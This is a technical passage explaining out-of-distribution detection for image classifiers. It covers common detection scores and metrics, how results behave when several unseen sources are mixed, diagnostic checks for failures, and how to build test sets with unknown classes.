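# Out-of-distribution detection when several unseen sources appear together

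## Unfamiliar inputs, their sources, and how detection is measured

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising when an input is unlike the data a model was trained on. An ordinary classifier has no output for "none of these". It divides a total probability of one among the classes it knows, so it gives every input a familiar label, often with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network for classifying handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. They coined the field's name in that paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

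Within one hour, a classifier for photographs of 200 animal species might receive the usual photographs of those species mixed with close-ups of bark and woven cloth, photographs of species missing from its training set, and pictures from an image generator. The usual photographs are in-distribution (ID) data. The rest are out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from a class, a generator or a process absent from training. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, defines a distribution as OOD if nearly all of its probability lies in regions where the ID distribution has nearly none. It applies this definition to pairs of input and label, so a car labelled "car" is OOD for an animal dataset because that pair never occurs there.

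The unfamiliar images in this hour come from three sources. A source is one origin of OOD inputs, such as a dataset, an unknown class, an image generator or a malware family. How finely to divide inputs into sources is partly a choice. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) counts each dataset and each type of image corruption as a separate family, because the risks and the right response differ between families even when the broad type of change is the same. By that reasoning, ten new species might be ten sources, though they count as one in a benchmark that groups them in a single folder.

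A detector gives every input a score, and here a higher score means the input is more unfamiliar. The system rejects inputs whose score reaches a threshold and lets the classifier label the others. Many papers use the opposite sign, so some of the formulas below reverse the sign of the published versions.

Anomaly detection and open-set recognition have much the same aim as OOD detection. Anomaly detection treats everything normal as one group. A camera over a bottling line, for example, has to find the cracked bottles but need not sort the intact ones. Open-set recognition requires a model to label known classes correctly and reject unknown ones. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, regard open-set recognition and OOD detection as the same problem, usually tested in different ways. Open-set researchers split a single dataset into known and unknown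 classes, while OOD researchers treat one whole dataset as known and take unfamiliar inputs from others. Open-set researchers also discourage training on auxiliary unfamiliar examples, a practice called outlier exposure.

Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, distinguish the two fields differently, assigning new classes to open-set recognition and changes of appearance to OOD detection. But when they ran methods from each field on the other's benchmarks, those that did well on one tended to do well on the other, so the distinction affects how a detector is tested more than how it is built.

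### Four standard scores

Four scores recur throughout the literature. All are post-hoc, meaning they use the outputs or internal features of an existing classifier without changing it. For an input x, the classifier computes a feature vector h(x) in its last hidden layer, then uses h(x) to compute one number for each class j, the logit fⱼ(x).

Maximum softmax probability is the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, and the score is whatever the top class leaves over:

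pⱼ(x) = exp(fⱼ(x)) / Σᵢ exp(fᵢ(x)),  score = 1 − maxⱼ pⱼ(x)

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Add ten to every logit and the probabilities stay the same, so the overall strength of the response drops out. The energy score keeps it:

score = −T · log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

Here T is a constant, 1 in the simplest case. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the difference with two images. One came from CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs in ten classes used to train the network, and the other from SVHN, a set of street house numbers. Their top softmax probabilities were nearly identical, at 1.0 and 0.99, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

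The Mahalanobis score leaves the logits aside and works on features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean μⱼ of the training features in each class and one covariance matrix C shared by all classes, then take the distance to the nearest mean:

score = minⱼ (h(x) − μⱼ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − μⱼ)

The matrix C⁻¹ rescales the space so that a step in a direction where training features vary widely adds little to the distance. Some published "Mahalanobis" results also rely on additions to this formula. Lee and colleagues perturb the input slightly and combine several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. For a CIFAR-10 network tested on SVHN, the plain formula detected 54.5% of the house numbers when it accepted 95% of ID images. With both additions, it detected 96.4%.

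The formula assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud of the same shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested trained features for normality and found that they failed. Their nearest-neighbour score drops the assumption. It scales every feature vector to length one, z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example, z₍ₖ₎:

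score = ‖z(x) − z₍ₖ₎‖

They used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A drawback is that the system must store the training features and search them for every input.

### AUROC, FPR95 and OSCR

Suppose a detector scores 20 photographs of known species and 10 unfamiliar images. Sixteen of the known ones score below 0.20, and the other four score 0.30, 0.35, 0.40 and 0.70. The unfamiliar ones score 0.25, 0.32, 0.38, 0.50, 0.60, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95.

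AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. The OOD image scores higher in 189 of the 200 OOD-ID pairs here, so AUROC is 0.945. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. A threshold of 0.45 accepts 19 of the 20 known photographs. Three of the ten unfamiliar images also score below it, so FPR95 is 30%. This is a mediocre result, although the same detector looks excellent on the other measure.

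Papers define FPR95 in two ways. Liu and colleagues use the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs rejected at a threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the example, that threshold has to catch all ten OOD inputs, so it drops to 0.25 and rejects four known photographs, giving an FPR95 of 20%. FPR95 figures from two papers are comparable only if both use the same definition.

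Unlike AUROC and FPR95, the open-set classification rate (OSCR) takes account of whether the classifier labels the accepted photographs correctly. *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) introduced it as a curve that plots the share of known inputs the system both accepts and labels correctly against the share of unknown inputs it accepts.

Suppose the classifier mislabels the photographs that scored 0.35 and 0.40. Without any rejection, it labels 90% of known inputs correctly and accepts every unknown. At a threshold of 0.45, it labels 85% of known inputs correctly and accepts 30% of unknowns. At 0.20, it labels 80% correctly and accepts no unknowns. An operator can see from these figures that rejecting every unfamiliar image lowers the share of known inputs labeled correctly by ten percentage points.

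Researchers often summarize the OSCR curve by the area under it. *GHOST* (2025), which uses OSCR as its main measure, warns that this area, like AUROC, combines results from all thresholds, while a deployed system uses only one. It therefore also reports the share of unknowns accepted at the threshold where the correct classification rate is 95% of what it would be without rejection.

None of these measures reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 photographs in 10,000 are unfamiliar, a threshold that accepts 95% of ID data wrongly rejects about 500 ID photographs, along with at most 10 OOD ones.

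### Near, far, and familiar things that look different

Some unfamiliar inputs are much easier to catch than others. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data, as a new species resembles the known ones. Far-OOD inputs differ in content and in low-level appearance, as bark does. Zhang and colleagues measured AUROC on both groups for a CIFAR-10 classifier and for one trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes:

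| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Energy | 0.876 | 0.912 | 0.759 | 0.895 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |

The nearest-neighbour score performs best in both CIFAR-10 columns. On near-OOD images for ImageNet, it performs worse than plain softmax, and the Mahalanobis score is barely better than chance.

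These figures are from 2023, and error on the easier image sets has since fallen substantially. *TINS* (2026) uses CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, and adjusts its detector as inputs arrive. With ImageNet-1K as ID data, it reports an average FPR95 between 3.6% and 5.6%, depending on the order in which inputs arrive, over four image sets covering plants, animals, scenes and textures. A fixed CLIP-based detector averaged 25.4%.

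The near-OOD and far-OOD groups are less well defined than their separate scores make them seem. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues grouped datasets by content. Because ImageNet's thousand classes cover so much, they grouped its datasets by how poorly existing detectors performed, so "near" there means little more than "hard". *COOkeD* (2025) uses a clearer rule: near-OOD images show new classes in the same visual style, and far-OOD images show new classes in a different style.

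That rule depends on the distinction between semantic and covariate shift. A semantic shift introduces a new class, while a covariate shift changes how a known class looks, through blur, fog, snow or a different camera. A good classifier should still label a blurred fox as a fox, so most researchers count the image as ID, and a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) built benchmarks that test whether detectors reject new classes while tolerating changed conditions in the known ones.

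Detectors in 2023 mostly failed when the ID test set included known classes under changed conditions. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected ImageNet pictures to that set, near-OOD AUROC for maximum softmax probability fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and most other methods also lost more than 0.10. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Tracking the Discriminative Axis* (2026) studies it in a stream of unlabelled inputs whose conditions drift while known and unknown classes keep arriving.

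Generated images don't fit neatly into either kind of change. A synthetic fox belongs to a known class but comes from a process absent from training. In their 2021 survey, Yang and colleagues allow that some applications, including medical imaging, should reject anything that departs from the training data, whatever its class. Whether a synthetic fox should count as OOD depends on the system's purpose. A wildlife census should reject it because it would be a false record, but a program that sorts holiday albums should accept it as a fox. Whoever builds the test has to settle this before collecting images, because it determines whether rejecting the picture is scored as a success or an error.

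### Three meanings of "together"

Several unseen sources can appear together in a test set, in a batch or in a stream, and each strains a detector differently.

In a pooled test, the evaluator combines OOD inputs from several sources and measures detection on the whole set. Hendrycks and Gimpel did this as early as 2016. For their digit classifier, AUROC ranged from 0.85 on typeface letters to 0.99 on uniform noise, and the pooled figure was 0.91. If a detector scores each input on its own, pooling doesn't change those scores, but one threshold has to serve every source and the reader sees only one number. In the worked example, FPR95 was 30%. If the three accepted images are the only new species in the set, the detector missed every new species and detected all the other OOD images.

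Sources can also mix within one incoming batch. This matters for test-time adaptation methods, which update the model or the scoring rule from the unlabelled inputs they have just received, because each input can affect how the others are handled. *A Closer Look at In-Distribution vs. Out-of-Distribution Accuracy for Open-Set Test-time Adaptation* (2026) combined corrupted ImageNet images with corrupted images of held-out classes in two ways. In one, OOD inputs made up 25%, 50% or 75% of each batch. In the other, one to three batches of purely OOD inputs came between the ID batches. Existing methods were highly sensitive to the mixed batches but largely insensitive to the separate ones. The experiment mixes ID data with a single OOD dataset, so it gives only indirect evidence about batches with several unknown sources.

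When sources arrive one after another in a stream, what an adaptive detector learns from earlier inputs affects how it treats later ones. *TINS* tested the two extreme orders. Average FPR95 was 3.55% with all ID inputs first and 5.57% with all OOD inputs first. The gap was wider for an earlier adaptive detector, at 4.08% and 9.11% respectively. This test also varied only the order of ID and OOD data, not the order in which unknown sources arrived.

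Streaming data creates a further difficulty for systems whose classifier keeps learning new classes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning* (2025) found that simple output-based scores such as energy gave the strongest and most consistent detection in that setting. Results for the Mahalanobis score varied across learning methods because it relies on features that shift during training.

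A fixed detector with a fixed threshold gives each image the same score in any batch and any order, but its error rate still depends on the mix of images it receives. If the three accepted images in the worked example are again assumed to be the new species, then with those scores the detector would reject every image in an hour of only bark and cloth but accept every image in an hour of only the new species.

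## Work out what mixing sources does to a detector's results

The ten unfamiliar photographs in the worked example had a pooled AUROC of 0.945. If the three with the lowest scores are again the new species, they score higher than the ID photographs in 51 of 60 pairs, an AUROC of 0.85. The other seven score higher in 138 of 140 pairs, an AUROC of 0.986. The average of these two figures, weighted by each group's share of the ten photographs, is again 0.945.

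The two figures agree exactly, and they would for any fixed score and fixed ID set. To compute AUROC, take each OOD input in turn and find the share of ID inputs that score lower, counting a tie as half. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) calls this share the concordance fraction. AUROC is its mean over all the OOD inputs, and the mean of a pool is the mean of its groups weighted by their size. If source s supplies a share wₛ of the OOD inputs, then

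AUROC(pool) = Σₛ wₛ · AUROCₛ

FPR95 averages in the same way. Its threshold comes from the ID scores alone, so it is the same for every source, and the share of the pool that falls below it is the weighted average of the shares for each source:

FPR95(pool) = Σₛ wₛ · FPR95ₛ

In general, a measure averages across sources if each OOD input contributes a number that depends only on its own score and the ID data. The area under the OSCR curve also averages this way, because each OOD input contributes the share of ID inputs that score lower than it does and are labeled correctly.

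A fixed detector's result on a mixture is a weighted average of its results on the individual sources, so it can't be worse than the result on the hardest source, but it can easily be much better. Suppose ID scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, written N(0,1). Source A follows N(3,1), and source B follows N(0.5,1), so B overlaps heavily with the ID data. The difference between an OOD score and an ID score has variance 2, so a source with mean μ has an AUROC of Φ(μ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs is 1.645, so FPR95 is Φ(1.645 − μ).

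| OOD inputs in the test | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.983 | 9% |
| B only | 0.638 | 87% |
| Half A, half B | 0.811 | 48% |
| Nine tenths A, one tenth B | 0.949 | 17% |

In the last row, the detector accepts 87% of the inputs from B, and these make up just over half of all the OOD inputs it accepts. Many papers would still consider the results in that row good.

A reader who has only the pooled AUROC can still calculate the lowest AUROC the detector could have on a source of a given size. If the pooled AUROC is P and the source makes up a share w of the OOD inputs, the other sources contribute at most 1 − w to P, so the source's own AUROC is at least (P − (1 − w))/w. For P = 0.949 and w = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.49, so the detector may do no better than chance on a tenth of the OOD inputs.

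A detector's combined result depends as much on each dataset's weight as on its score, and dataset sizes often set the weights by accident. In *Dataset identity, not novelty*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested ImageNet classifiers on five OOD datasets with between 5,640 and 49,000 images each. Pooling all the images would give the largest dataset 56% of the weight. They instead took the plain mean over datasets, which gives each one 20%. They also note that averaging within the near-OOD and far-OOD groups first, then across the two groups, changes their CIFAR-100 results by more than one percentage point.

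### Two cases where AUROC and FPR95 don't average

The identity for FPR95 fails under the other definition, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs, because that threshold depends on which OOD inputs are in the test. In the example, the threshold is 1.355 for A and −1.145 for B. These wrongly reject 9% and 87% of ID inputs, which happen to be the same figures as before. Their average is 48%, but catching 95% of the even mixture requires a threshold of about −0.78, which rejects 78% of ID inputs. When B makes up one tenth of the mixture, about 35% of ID inputs are rejected, while the weighted average is 17%.

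The pooled FPR95 lies between those of the best and worst sources, because the pooled threshold lies between theirs, but it isn't the average. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) defined FPR95 with a threshold set from the anomalous scores, and summarised each detector by its average over the test datasets. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, still sets its threshold from the anomalous scores. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) found that papers cite one another while switching between the definitions of FPR95 without explanation.

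Both identities also require the ID inputs to stay the same. Suppose three cameras each supply their own ID and OOD photographs. One detector separates the two kinds perfectly within each camera, but it scores every photograph from the second camera higher than any from the first, and every photograph from the third higher still. If each camera contributes equally to the pool, a random OOD photograph and a random ID photograph come from the same camera a third of the time, and the detector then orders them correctly. When they come from different cameras, it orders them correctly half the time. Its AUROC is therefore 1 on each camera but 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.667 on the pool. A second detector with an AUROC of 0.708 both within and between cameras has a lower AUROC than the first on every camera but a higher one on the pool.

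This example is an instance of a theorem in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi, 2026). When a change in the mix affects both sides of the comparison, pooled AUROC depends on products of the groups' shares, so results for single groups no longer determine which detector is better. In the example, the perfect detector even outperforms the other on every mixture of two cameras.

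Such reversals also occur in real scores. Movahhedrad and colleagues compared 35 methods for flagging a language model's wrong answers on four tasks. In 66 comparisons on held-out data, one method beat another on every task but did worse on some mixture of them. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) uses the plain average over its test splits as its main result because a method can get a high pooled AUROC by ranking easy splits ahead of hard ones, without telling right answers from wrong ones any better within a split. For an OOD test, the remedy is to compare every source with the same ID inputs or, when the ID data differ too, to report results separately for each camera or site.

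### Settings chosen separately for each source

Results on a mixture sometimes fall below the weighted average of the published results for each source, even with the same ID inputs. This can't happen with a single fixed score, so the detector run on the mixture must differ in some way from the ones that produced the published results. The simplest difference is that the published results used a separate threshold or constants for each source.

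In the example, a threshold of 1.355 catches 95% of A and rejects only 9% of ID inputs. But a deployed system has only one threshold, and this one accepts 80% of B. Switching to the threshold that catches 95% of B would reject 87% of ID inputs.

Constants inside the score cause the same problem, which also affects AUROC even though AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that an earlier detector had parameters "tailored to each source of anomalies". Lee and Kang observe that the layer weights Lee and colleagues fitted for their Mahalanobis detector also differ between OOD datasets. The OpenOOD benchmark has since set aside separate OOD data for choosing constants, so that one setting can be used for every test set.

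Better tuning can't always recover the loss. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) say that the linear condition holds when the best AUROC on a mixture equals the weighted average of the best AUROCs on its sources. When it fails, no method that learns from ID data alone is guaranteed to approach the best possible AUROC on every source and mixture, however much data it has. They proved that the condition fails when the sources overlap with different parts of the ID data, if the available scores include the best one for each source.

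For example, suppose the ID photographs are one third foxes, one third deer and one third owls. Suppose also that the classifier's features for one unseen species are indistinguishable from those for foxes, and its features for another from those for deer. A score that ranks fox-like features as most unfamiliar puts the first species above all deer and owls and ties it with foxes, so its AUROC on that species is 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.833. A score that ranks deer-like features as most unfamiliar has the same AUROC on the second species.

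A paper that tuned the score separately for each species would report an average AUROC of 0.833. A single score must rank fox-like features above, below or level with deer-like ones. If it ranks fox-like features highest, the second species scores above owls, level with deer and below foxes, so its AUROC is 0.5. The even mixture then has an AUROC of 0.667, and the other two orderings do no better.

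### A score fitted to one source

Some detectors use OOD examples to learn a direction in feature space from the ID data towards unfamiliar inputs. If all the examples come from one source, the direction may point only towards that source.

In an extreme one-dimensional case, the ID data is Gaussian with mean 0, and two OOD sources are Gaussian with means +4 and −4, all with variance 1. A detector fitted to the first source scores each input by its position x, where a higher score means more likely OOD. Its AUROC is Φ(4/√2) = 0.998 on the first source but 0.002 on the second, because nearly every input from the second source scores lower than nearly every ID input. On an even mixture of the two sources, AUROC is 0.5, the same as guessing.

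The averaging identity still holds because the score is fixed after fitting. The mixture result is disappointing compared with the 0.998 a developer would get by testing the detector on fresh samples of the source used for fitting. Distance from the origin, |x|, has an AUROC of about 0.995 on either source and therefore on any mixture of them. This is 0.003 lower than the fitted detector's AUROC on the familiar source, but it avoids that detector's collapse on the other source.

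Lee and Kang derived a formula for the cases in between. They convert AUROC to a scale without a ceiling, d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUROC), which for two normal distributions with variance 1 is just the distance between their means. Let Δ be the displacement from the ID mean to the mean of a new source, and let θ be the angle between Δ and the direction that the detector learned from other sources. Lengths and angles here use the same rescaling as the Mahalanobis score. A direction fitted to the new source itself would reach d′ = ‖Δ‖. The learned direction reaches only ‖Δ‖ cos θ, so the loss is

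‖Δ‖ · (1 − cos θ)

In the example, the length is 4 and the angle is 180°, so the loss is 8 and d′ goes from +4 to −4. The table shows the results for other angles at the same length.

| Angle between the two sources | AUROC on the new source | AUROC on an even mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 60° | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| 90° | 0.500 | 0.749 |
| 120° | 0.079 | 0.538 |
| 180° | 0.002 | 0.500 |

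A pooled AUROC of 0.749 could thus come from a detector that is nearly perfect on one source and useless on the other.

In practice, the angle depends on whether the fit uses information about which known class an input is close to. Lee and Kang measured the angle between each OOD dataset and the average direction of the others on 11 ImageNet classifiers. When the fit had this information, as it does with raw features, the cosine averaged 0.418, an angle of about 65°. The average rose to 0.910, or about 24°, when the information was missing, for example when the fit used the distances to all classes sorted by size. Two unseen sources that resemble different known classes lie in different directions in the raw features, but their sorted distances can be similar.

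The formula assumes a linear score and the same covariance for ID and OOD data. Under those assumptions, its predictions had a correlation of 0.975 with the measured losses, which were large enough to erase much of the gain from fitting.

### An adaptive detector that expects one group

A detector that adapts to incoming data has no fixed score, so the averaging identity doesn't apply to it. DART, the detector in *Tracking the Discriminative Axis*, is an example of how adapting can go wrong. It keeps a running estimate of two means in feature space, one for ID inputs and one for all OOD inputs together, and scores each input by how close it is to one mean relative to the other. This method works if the OOD inputs form one group, as they might when a single new kind of vehicle appears on a road.

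An even mixture of the sources at +4 and −4 has a mean of 0, which is also the ID mean. Every input is then equally far from both means, so all inputs get the same score. Distance from the ID mean would still give about 0.995, so averaging the OOD inputs into a single mean loses information that could separate them from ID inputs. A real system also has to guess which inputs are OOD before it can average them. It might mistake one source for the whole OOD group and miss the other, as a direction fitted to one source would.

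The paper's error bound shows how errors depend on that axis. Let d be the vector between the two means, and suppose the variance of each group along it is at most κ. A threshold halfway between the means then misclassifies at most a fraction 4κ/‖d‖² of each group, a bound that is informative only when it is below 1. Mixing sources can increase the bound by shortening d and by spreading out the OOD group. In the example, mixing raises the variance of the OOD inputs from 1 to 17.

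Sources at right angles to one another lower AUROC much less than sources in exactly opposite directions, which are an extreme case. If n equally common sources lie at right angles, each at distance 4 from the ID mean, their joint mean is 4/√n from the ID mean. Projecting onto the axis between the ID mean and the joint mean gives an AUROC of 0.977 for two sources and 0.897 for five.

DART's published results let us compare a fixed score with an adaptive one on the same mixtures. The sources are ImageNet-O (photographs of objects outside ImageNet's classes), Places and SUN (two collections of scenes), and a set of textures. "Expected" in the table is the average of the AUROCs measured separately on the mixture's two sources.

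| Sources in each batch | Softmax, expected | Softmax, mixed | DART, expected | DART, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-O and Places | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.981 | 0.945 |
| Places and SUN | 0.846 | 0.843 | 0.936 | 0.912 |
| SUN and Textures | 0.861 | 0.855 | 0.946 | 0.948 |

The softmax score is fixed, so it should match the expected value apart from sampling error, and it is within 0.006 in all three rows. DART falls short of the expected value by 0.036 and 0.024 in two rows and matches it in the third. It still scores far higher than softmax throughout, though it drops to 0.681 when all five of the paper's sources are mixed. Its shortfalls don't correspond to the obvious similarities between datasets, since Places and SUN both consist of scenes.

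The paper attributes the mixed results to a ResNet-50, but the softmax figures fit the single-source results of its other ImageNet network, a RegNetY. The expected values in the table come from the RegNetY. On the ResNet-50, softmax alone would average 0.803 on the first pair, and sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference between that and 0.837.

### Precision, F1 and the precision-recall curve

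Precision is the share of rejected inputs that are OOD. F1 combines precision with recall, the share of OOD inputs that the detector rejects. Even when the detector and threshold are fixed, averaging either score across sources does not give the score for the mixture.

If a test set contains 1,000 ID inputs, 100 inputs from A and 100 from B, the detector with its threshold at 1.645 wrongly rejects about 50 ID inputs and catches about 91 inputs from A and 13 from B.

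| Test | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0.646 | 0.756 |
| B alone | 0.201 | 0.155 |
| Average of the two | 0.424 | 0.456 |
| A and B pooled | 0.675 | 0.587 |

Pooled precision is higher than precision on either source alone, because pooling combines the detections from both sources while the number of false alarms stays at 50. So adding a source that the detector mostly misses has improved its precision.

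Formulas make the cause clearer. Let c be the share of OOD inputs the detector catches, r the share of ID inputs it wrongly rejects, and φ the share of the whole test set that is OOD. Then

precision = c / (c + r(1 − φ)/φ),  F1 = 2c / (1 + c + r(1 − φ)/φ)

*Area under the ROC Curve has the Most Consistent Evaluation* (2024) gives the F1 formula in an equivalent form. At a fixed threshold, c averages across sources, but both formulas are nonlinear in c because it appears in the numerator and the denominator. φ also changes whenever a pooled test adds OOD inputs, but keeping it constant doesn't make the scores average. With 200 OOD inputs in every test, precision is 0.785 for A and 0.335 for B, an average of 0.560, while the even mixture gives 0.675.

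Papers often report AUPR, the area under the curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold. *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves* (2020) works out how this curve changes with the ratio of positive to negative examples, while the ROC curve stays the same. Random scoring gives an AUROC of 0.5 in any test, but its AUPR is about equal to the fraction of test inputs that are positive. Hendrycks and colleagues used one OOD input for every five ID inputs in all their tests, so random scoring always gives an AUPR of about 0.17 and the AUPRs of different sources are comparable.

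Even at a constant ratio, the pool's AUPR isn't the average of the sources' AUPRs. AUPR is roughly the average of the precision at each OOD input's score, and that precision depends on how many other OOD inputs score higher, whatever their source. An input from A can therefore contribute more to AUPR because inputs from B were added to the test. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) describes AUROC and AUPR as weighted averages of the false positive rate, with AUPR giving more weight to thresholds at which the detector flags few inputs, and the number flagged at a given threshold depends on every input in the pool.

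Precision is still useful to whoever reviews the rejected inputs, especially when OOD inputs are rare. Measuring it requires a test with a realistic mix, because no average of single-source results gives the correct value.

### Find the cause of a failure

When a detector does worse on a mixture than expected from its published results, the following checks narrow down the cause. These checks require a test set in which every OOD input is labeled with its source.

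1. Turn off any adaptation, fix all the constants, and set one threshold from ID data. Measure AUROC and FPR95 for each source against the same ID inputs, then on the pool. The pooled figures should equal the weighted averages apart from rounding. If they don't, look for ID inputs that differ between tests, or for an FPR95 threshold that depends on the OOD data.

2. Compare each source's AUROC and FPR95 with its published figures. If they agree, and the detector doesn't adapt, mixing has caused no further loss. The detector is weak on at least one source, and the mixture contains more of that source than the published average did.

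3. If some sources do worse than published, give each one back its own threshold and constants. If the published figures return, they came from separate tuning, and no single detector ever achieved them all.

4. If the score learned anything from OOD examples, fit it again on a different source. When the strong and weak sources change places, the score has learned to recognise a source. An AUROC well below 0.5 on one source is another warning sign, because it means the score points away from that source.

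5. If the detector adapts, turn adaptation back on and run the same inputs twice, once with a single OOD source in each batch and once with the sources mixed. Keep the share of ID inputs the same, and compute AUROC for each source separately both times. A drop that appears only in the mixed batches suggests that the detector is treating several groups as one. To confirm this, use the labels to measure how far each source's mean is from the ID mean, then how far the mean of all the OOD inputs is. If each source is far away but their joint mean is close, the axis has collapsed.

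A detector can fail more than one of these checks. For example, an adaptive detector whose constants came from a single source could fail both of the last two, and fixing the adaptation would not fix the other fault.

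## Build a test set with several unknown classes

Building a test set for those checks means deciding which classes the model knows and which it doesn't, how closely the unknown classes resemble the known ones, in what proportions they appear, how many times to redraw the split, and what to report. Some of these decisions affect the result more than the choice of detector does.

### Choose the known and unknown classes

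The easiest way to get unknown classes is to hide some classes of a labelled dataset during training. Open-set researchers have long used six splits of this kind, and *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. For CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST (handwritten digits), the model trains on six classes, and the other four appear only in the test. For CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, it trains on four CIFAR-10 classes, and the test adds 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. For TinyImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, it trains on 20 classes, and the other 180 are unknown. Researchers repeat each test with five different choices of classes and report the average AUROC.

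These splits leave out much of what a deployed detector receives. The unknown classes in each test come from a single dataset, so no test combines new species with bark and generated pictures. The splits also don't control how similar the unknown classes are to the known ones. Because the results pool all the unknown classes, they can't show whether the errors on TinyImageNet are spread evenly across 180 classes or fall mostly on ten.

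Hiding classes also changes the classifier. If a developer hides 40 of the 200 animal species, the test applies to a 160-species model that nobody will use. Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on the known classes and AUROC across the standard splits, so a split whose known classes are easy to tell apart may make the detector look better than it is. The number of known classes can also change which score is better. De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, ran CLIP-based detectors on random subsets of ImageNet's classes. As the subsets grew, a score based on the largest raw logit performed worse relative to one based on softmax. A developer who already has the final classifier should therefore keep it unchanged and collect unknown classes from elsewhere.

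A class missing from the classifier's training set may still have appeared in its pretraining data. Vaze and colleagues tested a vision transformer that had been pretrained on the "unknown" ImageNet categories, and it did better on them than its accuracy on known classes would predict. Xu, Kao and Keuper (2025), in *Informed Mixing*, raise the same concern about large pretrained models such as CLIP, whose training data contain many supposedly new classes. It helps to check the pretraining data as well as the classifier's training set, and to report separately any class that might appear in the pretraining data. The same precaution applies when the unknown sources are image generators.

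### Openness, and why to report the class counts instead

Openness is the traditional measure of how many unknown classes a test contains relative to known ones. Kareinen, Skyttä and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Set Plankton Recognition*, trace it to *Toward Open Set Recognition* by Scheirer and colleagues (2013). For k known and u unknown classes, its usual form is

openness = 1 − √(2k / (2k + u))

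The denominator adds the k classes the model should recognise to the k + u classes in the test. Openness is 0 when there are no unknown classes and approaches 1 as their number grows. The CIFAR-10 split has an openness of 1 − √(12/16) = 13.4%, and the TinyImageNet split has an openness of 1 − √(40/220) = 57.4%.

Papers print different versions of the formula. Xu and colleagues give √(2k/(k + u)), which comes to 110% for the CIFAR-10 split and falls as the number of unknown classes rises. The values they list instead match 1 − √(k/(k + u)).

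| Split | Known | Unknown | Openness, usual form | Openness listed by Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33.3% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 62.9% | 72.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57.4% | 68.4% |

Two papers' openness figures for the same split can therefore differ by more than ten percentage points. Reporting k and u avoids this problem and also preserves the class counts. Openness depends only on the ratio u/k, so it is the same for 6 known and 4 unknown classes as for 600 and 400.

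### More unknown classes don't make a test much harder

Openness would be a useful measure of difficulty if adding unknown classes made detection harder. In *Mitigating the ID-OOD Tradeoff in Open-Set Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of unknown classes while testing ROSETTA, a method that adapts a classifier to incoming images. ROSETTA turns the features of images that seem known towards the average direction of their class, and shrinks the features of images that seem unknown. The known images were corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. The unknown ones were corrupted SVHN house numbers from 2 to 10 digit classes, so openness ranged from 4.7% to 18.4%. The table gives OSCR on a scale from 0 to 100.

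| Unknown digit classes | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier without adaptation | 70.84 | 69.28 | 69.32 | 69.18 | 68.44 |
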